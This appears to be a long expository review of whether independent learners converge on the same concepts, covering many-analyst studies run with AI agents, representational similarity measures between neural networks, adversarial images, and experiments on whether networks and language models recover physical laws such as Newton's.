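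Two analysts who explore the same models can still report different results if they choose differently among the estimates. Suppose there is no real effect, and 100 independent estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest will be about 2.5 and the lowest about −2.5. If one analyst prefers high estimates and the other prefers low ones, and each reports its favorite, their results will differ by about 5 on average. Real models fitted to one dataset overlap a great deal, so the gap would be much smaller, but it would arise in the same way.

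Readers would find this hard to detect from a final report. An AI reviewer from a different company found no major errors in 137 of 160 reports (86%) and passed both sides about equally often. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics assessed 40 of the reports, and at least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of them. These reviewers saw a summary of the chosen method, much as a journal reader would, but not the 99 models the analyst had discarded. They also agreed only weakly about which reports were sound, so a pass does not show that an analysis was the right one for the question.

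Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with all the results that other acceptable analyses would give. For immigration they collected 4,392 analyses that had passed review, of which 71% gave a negative effect. For a reported result t, they define the m-value as

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with results ≤ t) and (share with results ≥ t)

If researchers reported typical analyses, 5% of their results would have an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% of the human teams' results did. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of selective reporting. However, the m-value depends on which analyses the AI systems produce, and about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the AI analysts never tried. Some human results may therefore look extreme only because the comparison leaves out analyses like them.

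### 150 AI analysts and one market

Gao and Xiao also ran an AI version of Menkveld's finance study. They gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records, about seven billion rows, for a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents worked separately and had no assigned beliefs. Each estimated the yearly rate of change in six features of the market between 2015 and 2024. Gao and Xiao measured disagreement by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates.

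| Feature of the market | Middle half of estimates spans (percentage points a year) | Choice that best explains the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (the gap between buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | Using logarithms or not |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Using logarithms or not |
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Which measure of predictability to use, and whether to keep its sign |
| Realized spread (what traders earn from that gap) | 5.28 | How to weight trades of different sizes |
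| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | 10.34 | Which measure to use |
| Volume | 10.69 | Counting dollars or shares |

Agents who measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those who counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both groups were right about the same trades, because the fund's price nearly tripled over the decade, rising about 11% a year. If the number of shares traded falls by 4.6% a year and the price rises by 11%, the dollar value traded rises by about 6%. Anyone who knows the price can therefore convert one result into the other. Among agents who made the same choice of measure, the spread almost disappeared, falling to between 0.11 and 0.25 points.

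Market efficiency is harder to turn into a calculation. Many agents measured how well one price change predicts the next, a number that is positive if rises tend to follow rises and negative if falls tend to follow them. Agents who kept the sign found a typical change of −0.6% a year, and those who ignored it found +1.6%. Whether the market became more efficient depends on which calculation better captures what "efficient" means, and analysts cannot settle that from the trading records alone.

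Agents running on different AI models tended to choose different measures. Of the Claude Sonnet agents, 87% measured efficiency by how well one price change predicts the next. Every Claude Opus agent instead compared how much prices vary over long and short intervals. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents on OpenAI models. Where the concept was clear, these agents found almost the same trends as the Claude agents, including the same fall of 6.2% a year in the quoted spread. But 34 of the 35 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

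Written reviews by other AI systems did not bring the agents' results closer together. After reading them, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but they were no more likely to move towards the typical result than away from it. Gao and Xiao then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports. Within groups that were converging on one measure, this reduced the spread of results by 80% to 99%. Most of the change was imitation. For volume, 87% of the agents who had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either switch. In Aumann's theorem, agents converge because each treats the other's conclusion as evidence. These agents seem to have treated the reports as examples to copy, so their agreement is weak evidence about which measure is better.

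Human teams had used a wider range of methods. All 150 agents fitted a straight trend line, and none used the method based on relative changes that 58% of Menkveld's teams had chosen. The instructions asked for an average yearly change, which may have led the agents to fit one. Even so, a group of AI analysts can disagree less than competent people would.

Gao and Xiao also had AI systems work through the reasonable alternatives to the analyses in ten published studies. Depending on the study, 22% to 100% of the alternatives agreed with the published direction of the effect, and zero to 78% also reached statistical significance. A different analyst is thus more likely to find an effect in the same direction than to also find it statistically significant.

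### What the analysts have in common

Many-analyst studies measure the effect of different methods more than the effect of different conceptual frameworks. If one statistician counts arriving immigrants and another counts resident immigrants, each understands the other's measure and could run the other's program and get the same number. All the analysts use regressions, margins of error and significance tests. They also start from data in which somebody else has already defined the variables, such as skin tone and red cards.

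A large group of AI analysts is less independent than it looks, because their models learned statistics from much the same human writing. Assigning a model a belief changes what it looks for but doesn't give it new concepts. As expected, AI and human analysts use many of the same measures, but this is weak evidence about whether a learner without that training would find those measures natural. The experiments with fishermen and Itza' Maya come closer to testing different ways of thinking, although all the participants were human and knew what an animal and a disease were.

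None of these experiments tests whether disagreement fades as data accumulate, since each group of analysts had one fixed dataset. More data of the same kind might not settle some disagreements. If one analyst thinks immigration explains attitudes to welfare and another thinks some unmeasured difference between countries does, further surveys may fit both explanations equally well (non-identifiability). A deeper test of frameworks would have to give learners raw signals instead of labelled columns, so that they must find their own variables.

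## Measurements of how alike neural networks represent the world

Neural networks that learn from images have to find their own variables. An image classifier starts with the brightness of pixels, and its designers don't program it to detect edges, fur or wheels. Each layer turns the image into a long list of numbers, which is that layer's representation. If separately trained networks arrive at similar representations, that is some evidence that the data favour certain concepts over others.

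### Neighbours and distances

To compare two networks, researchers show both the same items and check whether items that are close together in one are also close together in the other. If one is an image network and the other a language model, they give the image network a picture and the language model its caption. They can't compare the lists number by number, because two networks may use lists of different lengths or put the same feature in different places.

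Suppose three networks each place five pictures along a line. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.)

| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Car | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Network C | 0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 10 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of each item's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. Let k be 3. The horse's three nearest neighbours are the dog, cat and car in Network A, and the car, lorry and dog in Network B, so two of the three match. The other four pictures have the same three neighbours in both networks, and the score is

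(1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.93

This is less impressive than it looks, because each picture has only four possible neighbours, so two unrelated networks would score 0.75 on average. With n items and k neighbours counted for each, the chance score is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

Networks A and C score a perfect 1, although A separates animals from vehicles and C puts the dog, horse and car almost in the same place. Measures of global geometry detect this difference. The most common is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Researchers shift each network's representations so that they average zero, then multiply the lists for items i and j together, number by number, and add up the products to get K(i, j). Summing over all pairs of items,

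CKA = Σ K_A K_B / √(Σ K_A² × Σ K_B²)

CKA is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. It is 0.96 for A and B but only 0.69 for A and C, so by CKA B is more like A, while by the other measure C is. Much of the argument about whether networks are converging comes from such differences between measures.

### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) found that four image classifiers trained on the same data shared only part of what they learned. The networks differed only in their random starting values, and all were about 59% accurate. Li and colleagues matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity was most closely correlated with it. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, while the worst matches had correlations of about 0.3. Groups of units often covered the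 same range of features but divided it up differently.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes much further and argues that networks with different designs, data and goals "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same events, and a good enough learner can infer the events from the shadows.

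Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that solved more tasks represented images more similarly, while weak networks varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image and its caption, they checked how many of the nearest neighbours, the items represented as most similar, were the same in both networks. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision networks. The overlap reached only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, though this is far above chance. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

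They propose three causes. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks' representations to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Networks also have an inductive bias towards simple solutions, and this bias may be stronger in larger networks.

They also prove convergence for an idealized case, in which a network learns how often observations occur close together. The similarity it gives to observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

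log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

In a proof by Huh and colleagues, if gulls and beaches appear together four times as often as they would by chance, a network represents their similarity as log 4, whether it sees photographs or reads captions. The proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that neither loses any information. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture is equivalent to "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They found that more detailed captions improved the match between image and text representations.

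Opinions of the hypothesis differ widely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the proposed endpoint is a probability distribution over events in the world, which is not a representation and so cannot be what representations converge to. The hypothesis seems easy to repair, since networks could converge on a representation of that distribution.

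*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an objection that is harder to answer. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a network sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in poor light. The state might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "horse or cow in poor light". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and correlations alone cannot solve it. Similarity scores measure whether two networks arrange a set of items alike, but not what either arrangement represents.

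### Correcting for size

Larger networks can also look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such effects. The first comes from width, the number of dimensions in a representation. When a network has many dimensions and researchers test it on few items, even unrelated representations have a CKA well above zero. This chance score grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items.

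The second comes from depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 40 layers have 960 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and deeper networks have more. Since capable networks tend to be both wide and deep, these effects could make networks appear to converge as they improve.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated version of an observed score s is

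(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ

With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision networks more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods and not on a shared global geometry.

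### Relations and distances at a global scale

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are close, while CKA is global and depends on how close they are. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the items. For the five pictures, networks A, B and C all have the same tree, which runs from cat to dog to horse to car to lorry.

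All 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with the size of the networks. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. When a 10% difference in length reduced a link's weight to 39%, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. Any such penalty would lower the scores, but stricter penalties also flattened their growth with network size at both scales, which is more informative.

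The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They used largely the same networks and the same 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and both found agreement about which items are related but much less about distances. They differ on whether the agreement about relations extends beyond neighbourhoods.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spanning tree is poor evidence on this point. Every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the networks shared. The tree score therefore mostly measures whether networks agree on nearest neighbours. Networks also shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but it is unclear whether that overlap grows with size.

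Shi and colleagues also question whether global convergence disappears. When calibration includes a search for the best layers, the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that really match. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but they tested only three sizes, so this result alone is weak evidence. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of four families. However, a different way of preparing the data reversed some trends even without a search over layers. Whether global geometry converges remains an open question.

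Two networks might rank all distances in the same order and differ only in scale. Shi and colleagues tested this by looking for a rule that would convert one network's distances into the other's while preserving their order. The best such rule explained almost nothing beyond what a straight-line conversion did. The vision and language networks therefore differ in which things they represent as more alike, as well as in the scale they use.

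### Coarse and fine structure

With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be other vehicles because the collection contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours in much larger collections. There, a vision network might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches it with a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. It stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead. They conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

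Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly due to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer to the original, which makes the test stricter. But scale does not explain why some pairs of networks keep their overlap. In their own experiment, the typical overlap between vision and language networks fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 images to 16,384, while the overlap between copies of one language model with different random starts hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues also found that networks of the same kind kept much more of their agreement.

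Missing information also explains only part of the difference. Longer captions brought vision networks and language models closer, but the improvement stopped at between 100 and 250 words. Even then, the correlation between a vision network's distances and a language model's was only 51% to 58% as high as the correlation between two vision networks' distances. Within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the figure was 77% to 85%, which does not quite fit the idea that disagreement grows with detail.

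Most of these tests used language models that are now several years old. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer ones and found that the match with vision networks stopped improving with ability when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests. The earlier trend partly continued when they used tests closer to predicting text.

### What training decides

More data does not always make networks more alike, as Shi and colleagues showed with a very simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Many internal arrangements reconstruct the input equally well, because the second half of the network can undo whatever the first half does. In ordinary training, the random starting values determined which arrangement a network ended up with. None of 48 pairs of networks met the standard for agreement at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did in the limit of unlimited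 data. Agreement became reliable from 4,096 examples upwards when Shi and colleagues added a standard penalty on large weights, an inductive bias that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

In another idealized case, they trained pairs of networks on data from the same process, giving the two networks in each pair different goals. The two networks eventually put all the distances among eight test items in the same order. None of the 96 pairs did so with up to 268 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. The distances themselves stayed different however much data the networks had.

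Similar representations may also lead to different answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple test could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. Models were slightly more alike on problems that most of them failed than on problems that most solved, except in mathematics, where the reverse was true.

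Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score need not reflect anything the networks learned. Usama and Chang did not calibrate their scores, and they compared representations with thousands of dimensions on groups of only about 200 problems, conditions in which Gröger and colleagues would expect scores to be most inflated. The drop in scores from early to late layers is more informative than how high either score is.

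### Networks and people

Psychologists often compare networks with people by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 kinds of object. They simulated the same choices for VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier, by finding which two of three pictures it represented most alike and counting the third as the odd one out. They then looked for a small set of dimensions to predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

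People's choices depended mostly on dimensions of meaning, such as whether something was food or an animal. The network relied more on dimensions of appearance, such as whether something was round, green or stringy, or on dimensions that mixed meaning and appearance. Four other networks showed the same tendency. A classifier only has to give the right label, so it can use whatever visual cues predict that label.

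A network's training goal seems to affect how closely its representations match people's. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares networks with the same design, training images and random starting weights. Some learned to name categories, and others learned to reproduce a language model's representations. The second group matched people's similarity judgements better. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports that vision networks lack the layered structure of human concepts, in which a thing can be a poodle, a dog and an animal at once. Further training on simulated human judgements made the networks' representations more like people's.

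*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and its close successors matched human ratings of meaning better than GPT-3.5 did, and that the match improved with model size. The models differed most from people on animacy, or how alive something seems.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) described each of 162 vision networks by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. People found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most shared. Eighty percent of the most shared dimensions concerned meaning, alone or together with appearance. Networks with more of these shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better.

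This is some of the best evidence that networks converge on concepts people would recognize. But even the most widely shared dimension scored only 0.54 out of 1, and the unshared dimensions contributed as much as the shared ones to a network's overall arrangement of objects.

### Adversarial images

Networks and people can agree about ordinary pictures and still use different concepts. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that people saw no difference. Other networks, including some trained on different photographs, often misclassified the same altered images. Networks can therefore resemble one another in ways they do not resemble people.

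In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether these alterations were meaningless noise. They altered photographs so that a network misclassified them, taking dogs for cats, for example, and then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. The labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, though people do not notice them. A person's concept of a cat and a network's can pick out different altered pictures even when they pick out the same ordinary ones, as "green" and "grue" pick out the same emeralds.

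Changing how a network receives its data may make its mistakes more like human ones. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan built classifiers that receive each image at several resolutions at once, with small random shifts and noise, and combine the predictions of several layers. An alteration to an image has to work at all the resolutions to fool such a classifier. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan searched for such alterations, the altered images often looked to people like the category the classifier reported. Other researchers soon showed that stronger attacks could still fool the classifiers, and that their design had partly hidden their weaknesses from the usual tests. The experiment suggests that describing the input differently can make a network's errors look more human, but it doesn't suggest that the classifiers had learned human concepts.

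### The problem of shared data

Nearly all these networks learned from data made by people, who chose what to photograph, put it in the middle of the frame and wrote the captions, often for the same websites. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce agreement about broad categories, and Usama and Chang cite evidence that overlap in data and tasks makes representations more alike. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like systems and keep the designs that suit available hardware.

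Mahner and colleagues (2026) found that differences in training data did not explain which dimensions networks shared. That counts against one particular dataset being responsible, but people had made or selected the images in all the datasets. The researchers also found that networks with more shared dimensions better predicted activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects. Macaques do not read captions, so this agreement cannot come from human language alone. But they share much of their visual system with people, and the experimenters chose the pictures.

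A cleaner test would train networks on simulated worlds, or on recordings that nobody had selected or labelled with human categories. The networks would have different designs, goals and sensors, such as cameras for some and sonar for others. They would be trained on separate events and be given the same events only when researchers compare them. The researchers would choose the similarity measure and the layers to compare in advance, correct for similarity expected by chance, and include untrained networks.

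They would also need to vary the world. If networks with different designs become alike after learning in one world, and networks with the same design become different after learning in another, the world's structure explains these results better than the networks' design does. A natural latent, which can be learned from any large enough part of the data, would be a good candidate for what such networks should share. Adversarial tests should follow, because networks that agree on everything they normally encounter may still disagree on other inputs.

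## Experiments on whether networks learn the same physical theory

Physics allows a stricter test than similarity scores do, because researchers can generate data from a known law and check whether a network has found it. Mechanics is especially useful because physicists have several complete descriptions of the same motion, each using different quantities.

### Three descriptions of a mass on a spring

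Suppose a mass m is attached to a spring of stiffness k, and x is the mass's distance from its resting position. Newton described the motion of such systems with forces. Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton later described it with functions related to energy.

| Description | Variables | Central function | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | Position x, force F | F = −kx | Mass × acceleration = F |
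| Lagrange | Position x, velocity v | L = mv²/2 − kx²/2 | Rate of change of ∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂x |
| Hamilton | Position x, momentum p | H = p²/2m + kx²/2 | Rate of change of p = −∂H/∂x, and of x = ∂H/∂p |

All three descriptions give the same motion. The Lagrangian L is the energy of motion minus the energy stored in the spring, so ∂L/∂v is mv and ∂L/∂x is −kx. Lagrange's description therefore makes mass times acceleration equal to −kx, as Newton's does. The Hamiltonian H is the sum of the two energies, so ∂H/∂x is kx and the momentum changes at the rate −kx.

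One description can be more convenient than the other for a particular learner. A learner that records positions and velocities can use Lagrange's rule directly, but has to work out the momentum before it can use Hamilton's. Momentum is mass times velocity for a slow-moving mass, but this formula is inaccurate near the speed of light.

### Many formulas for one oscillator

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could use either Lagrange's or Hamilton's rule, or something else. For each physical system, a separate part of the network learns a function S of position and velocity. The network then combines x, v and the derivatives of S into 172 candidate terms. A final layer, shared by all the systems, gives each term a weight and adds them up to predict the acceleration. If S_x is the derivative of S with respect to x, and S_xv and S_vv are second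 derivatives, the two textbook rules are

Hamilton: acceleration = −S_x

Lagrange: acceleration = (S_x − S_xv v) / S_vv

When Fu and colleagues trained the network on a single spring, with mass and stiffness set to 1, it predicted the motion well. The correct answer is just −x, but 42 of the 172 terms had significant weights because many of them are equivalent. Suppose the network learns S = x² + xv + v². Its second derivatives are constants, so S_xx x equals 2x and S_vv S_xx x equals 4x. The network can produce −x by giving the first term a weight of −1/2, by giving the second a weight of −1/4, or by combining them in infinitely many ways. Fu and colleagues found that most of the significant terms were strongly correlated, and concluded that they mainly represented one theory.

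They then added a pendulum, a body under gravity and a spring whose mass moves near the speed of light. In one run, the number of significant terms for the original spring fell from 20 to 6, and the network used almost the same few terms for all four systems. Other runs differed only in the network's random starting values (the seed). One of these failed when the pendulum was added, another when gravity was added and a third when the fast-moving spring was added. All three had succeeded on the earlier systems, so networks that agree on all the data so far can still differ on the next system. Some networks that failed on a simple system recovered when harder ones were added.

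The order of the systems mattered too. In the run just described, the surviving terms were all multiples of x, and none contained S_x, which appears in both textbook rules. Fu and colleagues think this happened because the run started with the simple spring. In runs that started with harder systems, the networks relied more on S_x and on velocity. This resembles Cushing's suggestion that one version of quantum mechanics became standard because of the order in which ideas were introduced.

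### From Hamiltonian to Lagrangian

To classify what each network had learned, Fu and colleagues compared S with the energy of motion T and the stored energy V. They called a network Hamiltonian if T and V entered S with the same sign, and Lagrangian if the signs were opposite. After training on the spring or the pendulum, more than 90% of networks were Hamiltonian. Starting with the gravity system, the networks shifted to the Lagrangian form. The researchers also measured how well each textbook rule could be rebuilt from the network's terms, where 1 is a perfect fit. For a double pendulum, Lagrange's rule scored 0.97 and Hamilton's 0.73. For the fast-moving spring, both scored above 0.999.

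Fu and colleagues conclude that AI scientists agree and that "the Lagrangian is all you need", but the architecture accounts for part of this result. They acknowledge that the Hamiltonian form cannot fit the harder systems well because the data consist of positions and velocities, so the shift to the Lagrangian is not very surprising.

The data alone may also not have forced the shift, because for any acceleration in one dimension, some function S satisfies −S_x = acceleration. The single term −S_x could therefore fit all six one-dimensional systems in the study, although S would not always be the usual energy. The sign test has a related weakness. For the simple spring, x²/2 + v²/2 and x²/2 − v²/2 both give −S_x = −x, yet the test classifies the first as Hamiltonian and the second as Lagrangian.

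The evidence that networks trained from different seeds agree is also weaker than it looks. Fu and colleagues compared 50 networks by the main direction in which their weighted terms varied, and found high correlations. They report that, for the simpler systems, this direction mostly corresponds to the true acceleration. Any two accurate networks must agree on the acceleration, so the correlations largely measure whether the networks' predictions agree. All the networks also shared one design, and none could use a theory outside the 172 terms.

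### A transformer that predicts orbits

A general-purpose transformer has no such terms built in. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, solely to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions for solar systems it had not seen.

To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics as well, the researchers developed an "inductive bias probe". It tests how a network generalizes from a few examples of something new:

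1. The researchers choose a description of the world to test. For orbits, they chose the quantities that determine the motion in Newton's theory, namely the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Together these are called the state.
2. They invent 100 small tasks. In each, the correct answer is a simple function of the state, and the network sees the answers for 100 examples.
3. They train a separate copy of the network on each task, then ask every copy about orbits for which it has not seen an answer.
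4. For each pair of orbits, they measure how similar the copies' answers are.
5. They compare these similarities with those of an "oracle", a learner that receives the state directly. If the network also generalizes from the state, it should give similar answers for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle does.

The probe tests whether the network's extensions of a few examples follow the proposed description. It does not mark individual answers right or wrong, because a few examples can be extended in several reasonable ways. The orbit network's extensions did not follow the description. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

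The researchers also trained the network to predict gravitational forces, then used a program to search for a short formula that summarised its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

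Experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. When a network had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its board still allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. The network seems to have grouped together boards that allow the same next moves, which is all it needed to predict a legal move.

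### Whether the test damages what it measures

Training a network on a new task changes it, so a poor result might show only that the new training erased something the network had learned. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment without altering the network, looking for a fixed linear formula that could read the force from the network's internal activity. On solar systems outside the range of the training data, the formula's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After retraining of the kind used in the original study, the correlation was 0.05.

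Retraining had made speed and distance harder to read from the network, but not mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. A linear formula applied to the planets' positions alone reached only 0.45, so the network had done much of the force calculation. When they summarised the readings as a formula, it contained a 1/r² term and a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass.

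These results are compatible with the probe's failure. A successful reading shows that someone who already knows about forces can find them in the network. It doesn't show that the network relies on them when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also points out that several different descriptions may be readable from the same network. The orbit network probably contained much of the information in Newton's law without using it as a general law.

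### How to get Kepler or Newton

Liu and colleagues made three changes to the learner to find out what would make the Newtonian description appear. One change was to give their networks continuous coordinates. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, and had learned only roughly which labels were neighbours. In its internal map, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds, which made distances hard to calculate.

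This caused small errors to build up as the network predicted each position from the last, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With both changes, networks predicted orbits better than networks that used labels, but they did so as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the whole record.

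The third change was to let the network see only the last two positions. Newton's law makes this enough. For a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The two positions show how the planet was already moving. Only the acceleration is missing, and it depends on the current position alone because every simulated sun pulled equally hard. Liu and colleagues then scored how well a linear formula could read each kind of quantity from the network, with 1 as a perfect score.

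| Past positions the network can use | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that used ellipses predicted future positions more accurately, because a long record helps to average out noise. Anyone choosing between the networks by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked Kepler's description over Newton's. The experiment shows that a suitable inductive bias can lead a network to a theory, but not that a network would find the right bias by itself, since Liu and colleagues knew in advance that Newton's law needs only two positions.

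The two networks' theories are also more similar than their names suggest. If the sun's pull is known, two nearby positions are enough to calculate the ellipse, and both descriptions predict the same orbits. Their predictions would differ in a system with two suns, where a planet's path is no longer an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's description would predict better in unfamiliar situations like this, but did not test it.

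In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the labels but measured each planet's position relative to its star. They also trained the network to predict how its internal representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. Together these changes raised the agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect, though the result comes from a single random seed.

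More accurate predictions did not always follow physical laws more closely. Among networks that already used relative positions, the extra training cut the error in predicted positions by about a third. But it also increased the drift in angular momentum, which stays constant along a real orbit, by about 60%.

### What narrows the choice of theory

In all these experiments, the data covered a narrow range, and a network could predict it accurately with more than one theory. The orbit transformer's 10 million simulated solar systems left out the pull of planets on one another, so every planet moved in an ellipse. The data therefore did not favor Newton's description over Kepler's, and more solar systems of the same kind would not have changed this.

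New kinds of data helped more, as when data from the pendulum and gravity ruled out networks that fitted only the spring. Changing the learner also narrowed the choice. When it could use only two past positions, the force became easy to read. But neither approach guarantees a unique theory. More than one rule could still fit all six one-dimensional systems that Fu and colleagues used, and a different inductive bias would have favoured a different description of the orbits.

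### Networks that have read physics textbooks

Training small networks only on positions shows what the data and the learner's design can determine without human theories. Large language models have been trained on the theories of Newton, Lagrange and Hamilton, so if two such models explain a spring the same way, they may both have learned the explanation from people.

A model that has learned a theory may not apply it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also describes a small test of three language models from 2025. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the gravitational force, without being told what the values represented, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor. More recent studies test newer models on laws that no textbook contains.

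In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) let 11 language models experiment in 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, after warning them that the laws might differ from our own. To pass a world, a model had to both predict and explain its physics well enough. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed 50% of the worlds within five attempts, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, although its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a type of law early and then adjusted the numbers. Both models struggled most in worlds with hidden structure, such as unseen particles or an extra dimension, where they had to add a latent variable.

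*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 118 problems from current science. When two models tried the same problem, the one whose formula fitted new data better also did better on scientific validity only 53.6% of the time, little more than chance. In one nuclear physics problem, the best-fitting formula contained a peak that does not exist.

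Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could find new terms added to published formulas. Most models averaged close to 50, the score for finding the published formula but none of the additions. GPT-6, the strongest model, averaged 72, so it was much less limited to the published formula.

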